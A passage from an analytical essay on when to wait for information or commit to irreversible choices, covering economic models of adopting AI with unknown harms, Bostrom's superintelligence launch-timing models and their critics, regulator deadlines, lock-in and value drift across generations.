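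Tewari's numbers are illustrations, not estimates. He works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the subject. His model assumes that a firm knows in advance exactly how much skill a pilot will give it. A real pilot may teach nothing, or its lessons may stop being useful when the next version of the technology comes out. A firm running a pilot, like anyone calling for more research, should decide beforehand which results would be enough to make a decision. Otherwise, Tewari warns, the pilot can become a permanent expense that never leads to one.

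### Technologies whose harms are unknown

Tewari's pilot makes a firm better at using AI, but it doesn't reveal whether AI is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If it happens, every sector that has switched will want to return to the old technology, but some won't be able to.

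In the main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster lies ahead. If one does, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the probability that one lies ahead. By Bayes' rule, that probability falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 such years and to about 3% after 40.

A sector should adopt the technology when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from a year's exposure to disaster. In the slower case, the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and by year 20 the new one produces about 13% more. The chance that a disaster arrives within a year and leaves a given sector stuck is about 0.21%.

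In the least dangerous sector, being stuck would mean losing about 50 times the old technology's annual output. Multiplying this by 0.21% gives an expected loss of about 11% of a year's output, which is less than the 13% gain, so the sector should adopt. In the most dangerous sector, being stuck would mean losing about 370 times annual output. The expected loss is about 78% of a year's output, so the sector should wait. All sectors have adopted after about 40 years.

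If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that harm grows along with the technology's capabilities, so a faster-growing technology does more damage once a sector is stuck with it. But the size of this effect depends heavily on their choice of numbers. They discount the future at 4% a year, so harm that grows by 3.8% a year forever hardly shrinks in present value. If people found a remedy within a few decades, the case for such a long delay would be much weaker.

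Without regulation, firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore some of the harm to others. They might also start with the wrong sectors. AI disinformation, for example, might be very harmful to democracy but profitable for social media companies. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve the outcome by temporarily barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors.

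Their case for going slowly depends on how people learn. In their model, society is equally likely to discover a disaster whether every sector uses the technology or none does, so it learns just by letting time pass. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They leave experiments to future work.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover a technology's harm only by using it. The more widely they use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the harm before the second period.

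Suppose that fully adopting a technology brings a benefit of 100 per period, but there is a 35% chance that it also does 300 of harm per period. If a planner cannot learn whether it is harmful, adoption is worth 100 − 0.35 × 300 = −5 per period, and she should not adopt it. If full adoption would reveal whether the technology is harmful, and she could then withdraw it, she should adopt it at once. She expects to lose 5 in the first period. She would keep the technology only if it is harmless, so she expects to gain 0.65 × 100 = 65 in the second, for a total of 60.

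If adoption is irreversible, adopting fully is worth −10, because she learns the truth but can't use it. Adopting at half scale is still worthwhile. It gives her a 50% chance of discovering the harm if there is any, and she expands only if she discovers none:

| | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|
| First period at half scale | −2.5 |
| Harmful and discovered, stuck at half scale (17.5%) | −17.5 |
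| Harmful but undiscovered, expanded to full scale (17.5%) | −35 |
| Safe, expanded to full scale (65%) | 65 |
| **Total** | **10** |

The planner in this example is pessimistic, and the chance to learn makes her adopt more than she otherwise would. It should make an optimistic planner more careful. If the chance of harm were 30%, a planner who could not learn would adopt fully, while one who could learn would do best to start at about 58% of full scale.

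The pessimistic planner has reason to act early only because she can't learn any other way. If laboratory tests over the same period would give her the same 50% chance of discovering the harm, she should wait, because waiting would be worth 65 − 35 = 30, compared with 10 for half-scale adoption.

Which assumption is more accurate depends on the technology. Gans thinks laboratory testing works when a product behaves in the world much as it did in the test, as drugs and building materials often do. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A trial of AI in a school might show that students lose motivation when a machine can write their essays, but miss the benefits of personal tutoring that would take years to appear.

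### Limited releases

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to a company with a new AI system. The company can release the system to everyone, or first to a small group of users to look for harms. A small release is worthwhile when the harm is very uncertain and the company can still withdraw the system.

The initial group of users doesn't need to be large if the first users reveal the most. Suppose the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of users. A group a quarter of the size needed for certainty then gives a 50% chance, and a group 1% of that size gives a 10% chance. Project Glasswing has been cited as an example. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos to learn about the model's risks.

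An unregulated company will tend to test on too many people, because it doesn't bear all the harm and is probably more optimistic than the public. Taxing the harm doesn't fully solve this, since an optimistic company expects to pay little tax. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator decide whether a system needs a limited trial, then use the results to decide on wider release.

In their model, harm is proportional to the number of users, which makes a small trial safe. Harm doesn't always scale this way. A trial release of an organism that spreads by itself could do as much damage as a full release, and so could a single user who builds a weapon. In such cases a small trial already carries most of the risk, so it isn't a compromise between waiting and committing.

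### Collingridge's dilemma

Gans's planner is in a position that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. In Gans's example, wider adoption makes harm easier to discover but also leaves the planner stuck with more of it.

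Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactors, and the industry stayed on that path even though other designs might have been safer or more efficient. He worries that AI research could narrow in the same way, leaving a regulator with no good alternative when a harm appears. He suggests funding several approaches to AI even while one dominates the market.

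How bad the dilemma is depends partly on choices people make at the start, although it is sometimes taken to mean that they will always act either too early or too late. In the example, the technology was worth 10 to a planner who couldn't reverse adoption and 60 to one who could. The first planner would gain far more by finding a way to keep adoption reversible than by working out the ideal scale for an irreversible start. A city trying out a new transport system, for instance, could keep the old buses running for a few years. This costs money, but it may be worth it even if the city never goes back to them.

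### Time, use or neither

Anyone who proposes to wait for more information can ask whether knowledge will grow with time, with use, or with neither.

If knowledge grows with time, waiting can be worthwhile under the conditions that Arrow and Fisher set out. For example, conservators can improve their methods on other finds while the tomb of China's first emperor stays shut.

If people can learn about something only by using it, waiting teaches them nothing. They should look for the smallest trial that could change their minds, provided that they can stop it and that keeping it small limits the harm. If no such trial exists, they must choose between committing fully and doing without, and waiting a few more years won't make that choice easier.

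Sometimes neither waiting nor acting will teach decision-makers much. For example, ten years of using a nuclear waste store would reveal little about whether it will leak in ten thousand years, and so would ten years of waiting. In such cases, decision-makers might as well decide on today's evidence, unless acting will be cheaper or safer later for some other reason.

The answer often differs between parts of the same decision. For example, some AI safety research can be done at any time, while some requires finished AI systems to study. People can then start on the part they can learn about only by trying it, and postpone the part they will learn more about by waiting.

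## What delay costs, and how to find the best date

In the treaty example, a year's delay lost 10% of the treaty's value, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. For larger decisions, somebody has to work out how much is lost by waiting, and the answer depends heavily on whose losses count.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the largest case, a delay in developing the technology to settle space. On an impersonal view, which counts the value of possible future lives, such a delay loses an enormous amount of value, because the energy of the stars goes to waste when it could be supporting vast numbers of good lives. Bostrom concluded that humanity should still be careful rather than hurry, because the future could be so long that even a very long delay would use up little of it.

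Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years, each equally valuable. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Cutting that risk by one percentage point would add 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years, to humanity's expected future. On an impersonal view, it would be worth waiting almost that long for that reduction.

For people alive today, a delay of 10 million years is no different from never. On a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes only by how they affect people who exist now, even a ten-year delay is a serious loss, because many of those people will die in the meantime.

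### A rule for the date

Suppose people have a dangerous technology that they can launch only once. If the launch goes well, they are safe for good. If it fails, everyone dies. Safety research makes a launch less risky while they wait, but each year also brings some chance of dying from another cause. Binder (2021) published a minimalist model of this choice, and the version here is close to his. It needs three numbers:

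- m, the background hazard, is the yearly chance of disaster while people wait.
- r<sub>0</sub> is the chance that a launch today would fail.
- s is the yearly rate at which safety research reduces that chance.

If people launch after T years, their chance of success is:

e<sup>−mT</sup> × (1 − r<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−sT</sup>)

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch then goes well. Waiting a little longer shrinks the first part at the rate m. If r is the launch risk at that point, waiting also increases the second part at the rate s × r / (1 − r). People should wait while the second rate is higher and launch when the two are equal, which happens when:

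r = m / (m + s)

Suppose the launch risk is 20% and falls at a rate of 25% a year. For someone with about 40 years left to live, the background hazard is ordinary mortality, roughly 1/40 a year. For humanity as a whole, it is the chance of extinction from other causes, set here at 0.1% a year for illustration.

| | Ordinary mortality (m = 1/40) | Background existential risk (m = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
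| Launch when the risk has fallen to | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| Best wait | 3.2 years | 15.7 years |
| Chance of success if launched today | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of success at the best date | 84% | 98% |

Two people who agree on every fact about the technology can therefore disagree by more than twelve years about when to launch, because one is thinking about her own death and the other about the end of humanity. Each would think the other's date a bad mistake. If the first person waited 15.7 years, her chance of success would fall to 67%, which is lower than if she launched today.

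Small errors matter much less. With ordinary mortality, any wait between two and five years gives a result within one percentage point of the best, so nobody needs to know these numbers precisely to choose a reasonable date.

The model counts only whether people reach safety, so it gives no value to the lives they lead while waiting. It treats every success as equally good and no failure as worse than death. It also assumes that the hazard and the rate of progress are constant, that a single decision-maker chooses the date with no rival who might launch first, and that nobody learns anything along the way that could change the plan.

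### The case for launching early

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a series of richer models for AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal heart condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make, because the patient will die without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence that goes well to cure most of what kills them.

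He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends on how much life people would gain. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good.

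The 97% figure compares launching today with never launching, so it can't justify launching today rather than in five years. A critic treated it as a level of risk that Bostrom finds acceptable. Bostrom replied that it describes only the conditions under which life expectancy would rise, and that the simplest model ignores fairness and people's dislike of gambles.

He then lets people choose the date. His formula is nearly the same as the simple rule, except that people also value the years they live before the launch. This lengthens the wait slightly, from 3.2 to 3.3 years in the example above. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the best waits for many combinations of risk and progress, including these:

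| Launch risk falls each year by | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

This table has 31.4 years where the published one has 14.3. A reader found the error by recalculating the figure, and Bostrom's formula gives 31.4.

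Very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch. Under the simple rule, with a 20% launch risk and ordinary mortality, people should launch at once if s is 10% or less, because even the first year of research saves fewer lives than are lost by waiting. If s is 30%, the best wait is about 3.2 years. At 100% it falls to 2.1 years, because researchers finish most of the work sooner. The best wait is longest at speeds in between, where research takes years but still saves more lives than are lost during the delay.

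Some of these answers are startling. If the risk is 80% and falls by 0.1% a year, people should launch immediately, because a 20% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 280 years on average, and they have only 40 years left without it. Anyone who finds this absurd should probably doubt that people value a 1,400-year life 35 times as much as a 40-year one.

Bostrom's mortality rate also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At his rate of one person in 40 each year, about 200 million people would die in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the population. The rates differ because most people die in old age, while the model gives everyone the same risk every year. At a rate of 0.75%, the best wait in the worked example is 7.7 years instead of 3.2. The true best wait is somewhat shorter than 7.7 years, because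 the death rate in a fixed group of people rises as they age, but it is still roughly double the original.

### Impatience and risk aversion

Bostrom next supposes that people care less about years that are further away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33, and the 40 years people already have are worth about 18, so a successful launch less than doubles what they have. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years. Where research is fast, discounting hardly matters, because the wait is short anyway.

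If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, that 29-year wait disappears again. Making it a thousand times as good would add little, because once the benefit is large enough, only the chance of living to receive it matters. A better life can also reverse the effect of impatience. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 6.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

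Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. To allow for this, Bostrom assumes a relative risk aversion (γ) of 0.26, a value taken from health economics research. This lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4 for the 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, and people launch when the risk has fallen to about 21%.

A γ of 0.26 still implies quite a high tolerance for risk. Someone with that attitude would accept a gamble with equal chances of dying today and of multiplying the discounted value of the rest of her life by a little over 2.5. At a γ of 1 or more, immediate death is infinitely bad under the same formula, so she would accept no risk of it. Bostrom shows that his results survive moderate changes to γ, but he doesn't consider values as high as 1.

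The economist Charles Jones found that this kind of assumption can determine the answer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he asked how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best running time depends heavily on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, and the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

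A simplified calculation shows how sensitive the best stopping date can be to γ. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, the extinction risk is 1% a year, and people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. The planner should stop when people have become rich enough to value it at ten times their annual consumption, because the benefit of another year's growth then equals the expected loss from the extra risk. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, with a chance of about 4%. As people get richer, they gain less from further growth and have more to lose by dying, and both changes happen faster when γ is higher.

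### Before and after AGI exists

So far, people could launch whenever they liked and safety research always advanced at the same pace. Bostrom's next model drops both assumptions. He separates the time until AGI is technically ready from any pause between that point and its release. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what the real one will be like. Afterwards they can examine the real one and use it to help with the research. He therefore assumes a burst of progress that soon fades:

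| Period | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| First months with AGI | 0.3 years | 70% |
| The year after that | 1 year | 25% |
| The next five years | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Later | No limit | 2% |

With these numbers, safety research in the first 1.3 years after AGI arrives cuts the risk by nearly half, whereas five years of research before AGI that lowers the risk by 5% a year cuts it by less than a quarter. If AGI is five years away and safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year until then, the best pause after AGI arrives is about four months for an initial risk of 20%, 1.3 years for 50% and three years for 80%.

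If people can also speed up the work before AGI, they often should. With an initial risk of 20% in the same case, their best plan is to build AGI at once, skipping the five years, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not offer it as a policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The lengths of these pauses come largely from the table of assumptions. Pauses of 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years recur in his results because he assumes progress slows at those points. Nobody has measured how fast safety research will advance once AGI exists. The more dependable lesson is to keep pausing while research is reducing the risk quickly, and to launch when it no longer is. The advice to hurry before the pause is weaker, because it relies on the burst of progress being just as large when researchers have had five fewer years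 to prepare.

Changes in mortality also affect the pause. If AI that falls short of AGI makes the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make bioweapons, more people will die during each year of waiting. A medical breakthrough would reduce those deaths. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. Bostrom calculates that they could then wait 50 years for safer AI with fewer deaths than in ten years of waiting at today's death rates.

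### Replacing a date with a policy

In these models people choose a date in advance and keep to it. Bostrom also considers what happens if they can test the system. At first they think the launch risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They run a new test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails its test 30% of the time.

One such test is quite informative. If safety work has cut each possible risk by a fifth before the first test, the average risk is 40%. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers it to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. The best plan is then a policy of launching soon if the system keeps passing and continuing to work if it doesn't, rather than a fixed date.

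Testing can make the launch earlier or later. When AGI is five years away and safety research is fairly quick, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another case, where AGI is available immediately, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off on balance in both cases, because with a fixed date they wait too long to launch safe systems and not long enough to launch dangerous ones.

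Bostrom's tests are crude, and better ones would be more useful. But he also treats each test as independent evidence. A flaw that escapes one test may well escape the next for the same reason, so a long run of passes may prove less than it does in the model. The tests also have value only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

### Who would want an earlier date

The best date for the average person may be too early or too late for others. In the worked example, someone who expects to live ten more years should want a launch today, when the risk is 20%. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait 4.7 years, until the risk is about 6%. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have reason to prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

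Many ethicists and policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick are badly off and can't wait for better odds. He points out that people in poor countries also have less time left on average than people in rich ones, because being younger on average doesn't fully make up for their shorter lives.

Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that people need about seventy good years and gain little from more. On that view, the young would have the strongest claim, and they would want a much later launch, because a failure could rob them of years that the old have already enjoyed. He thinks the view seems plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds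 would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

This shows that old people value their time, but it doesn't settle who should have priority when benefiting one group puts another at risk. A 20-year-old who dies in a failed launch loses most of an ordinary life so that someone else can have a chance at an extraordinary one. People also care about their relatives, so grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents. Bostrom guesses that these preferences roughly cancel out.

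### Objections to counting only people alive now

The strongest criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* came from the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in the paper's discussion on the forum LessWrong. He objected that Bostrom considers only how long and how well people live, while existing people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. He also expected readers to remember the paper's surgery metaphor and forget its assumptions.

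Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view isn't his overall position. He thinks it may be part of a more complex view, and that it makes sense to study such parts one at a time. He said the paper includes people's concern for their children as well as for their parents. He accepted that a wish for humanity to survive belongs in the impersonal analysis he had put off.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and called it "sociopathic" to be indifferent to what comes after the present generation. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. This overstates the case a little, because a generation with 40 years left would have needed at least a 3% chance of 1,400-year lives to justify the gamble. But under the go/no-go rule, they should have risked ending human history for a 5% chance, which is still a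 serious problem for the rule.

Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. For example, they spend far more on services for people today than on nuclear waste. Another commenter added that birth rates are falling and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He seems right on this point, since people can put their own families first and still give some weight to humanity's survival.

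Giving even a little weight to future generations makes the best wait much longer. One reader reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial extinction risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. The longer wait would reduce the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to 6%, and people could still expect about 1,000 years of life.

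This dispute matters more if safety research progresses slowly. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, the simple rule gives a wait of 1.3 years with ordinary mortality and 2.7 years with a background existential risk of 0.1%. If it cuts the risk by 10% a year, the waits are about five months and 29 years. People who disagree about ethics can therefore agree on a date only if they expect rapid progress.

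Other critics questioned the assumed outcomes. A commenter posting as cousin_it pointed out that AI could bring something worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls it. If every failure were as bad as a success is good, the launch risk in the worked example would have to fall to 4.5% instead of 9.1%, and the wait would rise from 3.2 years to 5.9. Success might also benefit only some people. If a tenth of the population received the longer lives and everyone else kept their 40 years, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk below 77%, but any risk would lower life expectancy for the other nine-tenths.

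Several readers asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a longer life. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would be a reason to launch later. He noted that longevity medicine has advanced slowly and that very few people sign up to be frozen. He shows how such progress would change the best date but doesn't estimate how likely that progress is, so readers can't tell how much his main results should shift.

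People who recalculate the best launch date every year will still reach it, because the launch risk falls as they wait. In the worked example, after one year the risk is down to 15.6% and the remaining wait has shrunk from 3.2 years to 2.2. One reader had worried that they would always find they should wait three more years, and would never launch.

### When a learning period should come

In most of Bostrom's models, AI is dangerous only at the moment of launch, which is partly why the best strategy in them is to rush to AGI and then pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes instead that every month with a powerful model in the world carries risk, as does every step to a stronger one. A slower pace by itself adds months of exposure to existing models and leaves the steps just as dangerous, so it helps only if researchers use the time to make AI safer.

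Gan models a regulator who wants to promise a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. The regulator also wants to promise that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't catch up. The regulator has to write the rules without knowing how productive safety research will be.

These promises can conflict during the move from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, which would take 18 months at full speed. With no added protection, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the risk nearly six times. If the lab used all its computing power for safety, this would take at least 17.2 months at the expected productivity. The deadline allows 30 months in total, so the regulator can't keep both promises if research is less than 57% as productive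 as expected. The true threshold is higher, because the lab also has to build the AI in those 30 months.

In Gan's solution, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research for a while and only then starts its original development path. This works because the lab's computing power doubles every six months in the model. After a year's delay, the lab has four times as much, so an eighth of the total can do the work that half would have done before. The rest is free for more safety research or for customers.

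In the scenario, this plan needs at most 21% more productivity than the minimum any plan would need to keep both promises. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is still 8%, compared with 75% for full-speed development at the expected productivity. Customers lose all of the value of the lab's services in the first two years, and 13% of the total value over five years.

Learning first isn't always best. Later research may be more productive, as Bostrom assumes, and its findings have less time to become outdated. But models released before a late pause have less protection, and if one of them breaks the ceiling, nothing done during the pause can undo that. People should therefore save most of their delay for the end if nearly all the danger comes from the final release, but if the earlier models are dangerous too, some of the delay has to come before them.

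Gan takes the scenario's figures from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Better evidence would be valuable even if it didn't change the research. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as expected, the lab could meet both promises with an initial learning period of only 7.5 months, and customers would lose about 4% over five years.

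## Committing early to forestall rivals or successors

In the treaty example, signing at once is worth 40 and waiting a year for certain knowledge is worth 54. Now suppose a rival may impose its own arrangement during the year, and that this would be worth −50 to the parties. If the chance of this is q, waiting is worth:

(1 − q) × 54 + q × (−50) = 54 − 104q

This falls below 40 once q exceeds about 13.5%, roughly half the 26% risk they could accept when the treaty might only disappear. Committing early to forestall a rival or successor is called pre-emption.

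The calculation assumes that a signed treaty keeps the rival out. If the rival could overturn the treaty as easily as it could step in beforehand, signing now would be worth 40 − 90q. Waiting would be worth more unless the rival were certain to act, so the threat would be no reason to hurry. If signing halved the rival's chance of success, the parties should sign once q exceeds about 24%.

The choice also depends on how bad the rival's arrangement would be. If it were worth 20 to the parties, they should wait unless q exceeds about 41%. If it were worth more than 40, they should wait even if the rival is sure to act. Parties to a bitter contest can easily underestimate each other's plans, which leads them to commit early when the risk of the rival acting is too low to justify it.

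### When a short lead becomes a permanent one

A rival can be worth forestalling long before it can lock anything in permanently. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill illustrates lock-in escape velocity with a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 in power very likely, then use the 20 to secure 40 more.

As with any lock-in, how long this lasts depends on whether the risk of losing power keeps falling. Suppose the leaders' first term lasts 10 years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and they have a 10% chance of losing power in each term. They would lose power eventually, but they would have about a 17% chance of surviving 17 terms, or 1.3 million years. If the risk instead halves each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have an 81% chance of never losing power, and nearly all the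 risk comes in the first 70 years.

Their opponents would therefore have to act during or before those early terms. If they waited until the technology for permanent lock-in existed, the outcome might already have been settled for decades. MacAskill thinks AGI is likely enough in the next few decades that a group could already reach escape velocity today. He thinks even the American Founding Fathers might turn out to have done so, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds their liberal ideas into institutions that AI enforces.

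The first step toward lock-in might look reasonable to nearly everyone. During a period of very rapid technological change, a government might introduce mass surveillance to stop people from making bioweapons, and the same surveillance would help it stay in power. Or the world might agree on a few minimal moral norms that later become much stricter.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a regime can use each period in power to secure one twice as long. The Soviet Communist Party held power for more than seventy years and still failed to secure the next ten. MacAskill relies on AI to change this. Anyone who wants to pre-empt a rival on these grounds should be able to explain how the rival would use its first ten years in power to secure the next twenty. Without such an explanation, the time before almost any opponent's victory could look like the last chance to stop it.

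### Successors who want something else

People may also want to commit early because their successors may have different goals. Suppose a government wants to make one large, irreversible investment against climate change. Research might soon reveal a better technology, but a party that doesn't care about the climate may win the next election. If the government waits, it may leave the choice to a successor who knows more about the technology but doesn't want to use it to limit climate change.

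A simple model shows why this can lead to decisions that are too early for almost everyone. Ten generations follow one another. Each can make an irreversible decision or leave it to the next, and the tenth must decide if nobody else has. Every generation's delay brings knowledge worth 3.5 points to everyone. But values drift by one step per generation, and a generation loses the square of the distance between its own values and those of whoever decides. From the point of view of any one generation, delay is worth:

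| Generations of delay | Gain from learning | Loss from value drift | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | −2 |

In a sequence of ten generations, each would like its grandchildren to decide, but reasoning backwards from the last shows that this won't always happen. The ninth, eighth and seventh would each gain by leaving the decision to the tenth. The sixth would have to wait four generations, so it would rather decide for itself. The fifth, fourth and third would then leave the decision to the sixth. The second would be four generations from the sixth, so it would also decide for itself.

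The second generation therefore decides, since the first gains by leaving the decision to the second. The second would prefer the fourth to decide, but it knows that the fourth would leave the decision to the sixth. If we treat the values of all ten generations as equally valid and add up their losses, the seventh should decide, because the total loss is then 210, compared with 485 when the second decides.

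The generations could do better if they could bind each other. The second might pay the fourth to decide on time, or later generations might pay earlier ones to be patient. A government can arrange something like a payment to an earlier generation by borrowing, so that people today consume more and their descendants repay the debt. A rule that obliges a particular generation to decide would also work if that generation obeyed it.

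These results depend on the loss from drift growing with the square of the distance. If the loss grew in proportion to the distance instead, each extra generation of delay would have the same net value, so people would either decide at once or leave the decision to the last generation.

How soon to commit also depends on whether values change suddenly or gradually. If there is a small chance each year that a charity's managers will lose interest in its mission, the founders can treat this like any other yearly risk and weigh it against what they expect to learn by waiting. If the managers' values instead change slightly every year, each year's managers will also differ slightly on whether to keep waiting. The founders may then have reason to spend the money much sooner, because they can't rely on later managers to stop waiting when they themselves would have.

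In another version of the model, each generation's values vary randomly around a shared average. A generation with typical values is willing to leave the decision to its successors, since it expects their values to be similar to its own. A generation with unusual values expects its successors to disagree with it, so it decides at once. The first generation with unusual enough values therefore makes the irreversible choice, and it is probably not the generation that the others would have picked to make it.

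Values can change because people have learned something about morality, but the argument so far treats any change as a loss. A generation that permanently fixed the moral views of 1750 would have kept slavery legal while believing it was protecting the future from corruption. The model doesn't distinguish drift from moral progress, because it treats every generation's values as equally good. People who want to bind their successors need some reason to think those successors will be wrong, not just different.

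Whether people who distrust their successors need to bind them depends partly on what the successors will be able to do. Suppose a weapon is nearly impossible to build today, and there is a 20% chance that people will want to build it in fifty years. If it will still be hard to build then, and they would have only a 10% chance of succeeding, the risk is 2%, and a permanent ban could wait until more is known. If it will be easy to build, and they would have a 90% chance, the risk is 18%, and a ban that can still be established today is worth much more.

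Greater power in the future is usually a reason to wait, because successors will be able to do more good with it. It becomes a reason to act now if people expect an outcome to be bad and think their successors might pursue it anyway. However, successors may also be better at making decisions, which would favour waiting.

### Letting competition decide

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers the possibility that, unlike in the cases discussed so far, nobody makes the decision. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

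His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming could feed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Nobody could have stopped this, since global coordination was impossible with Stone Age technology.

Something similar could happen to minds that run on computers. If their owners can copy and modify them easily, the most productive ones will multiply, and they may lose any traits that don't help them compete. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might no longer be conscious. In space, settlers who use resources for anything other than further settlement might lose out to those who use them only to expand.

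Bostrom had already raised this kind of worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he argued that the only remedy might be a globally coordinated policy to control evolution. The argument for acting early is that competition can change what people want. If people coordinate only after their values have changed, they will choose a future that suits the new values, and coordination will not have preserved the original ones.

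Assadi sees three ways to avoid this outcome:

- A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want.
- Separate groups could agree to restrain themselves, and enforce the agreement without a common ruler.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that groups can safely ignore their competitors.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, coordination or a strong advantage for defence, it is at least as likely as the absence of all three. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that coordination fails if none forms, and a 50% chance that defence has no strong advantage if both fail. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figure. He argues only that someone has to be very confident in at least one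 of the three to dismiss the possibility.

The last two ways weaken the case for hurrying. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing without an outside authority. They limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. Countries also restricted ozone-damaging chemicals without a world government. If defence is easy in space, groups that care about something other than growth could compete hard for a while and pursue their own values once they are safe. They would lose little by postponing coordination, provided they still had those values at the end.

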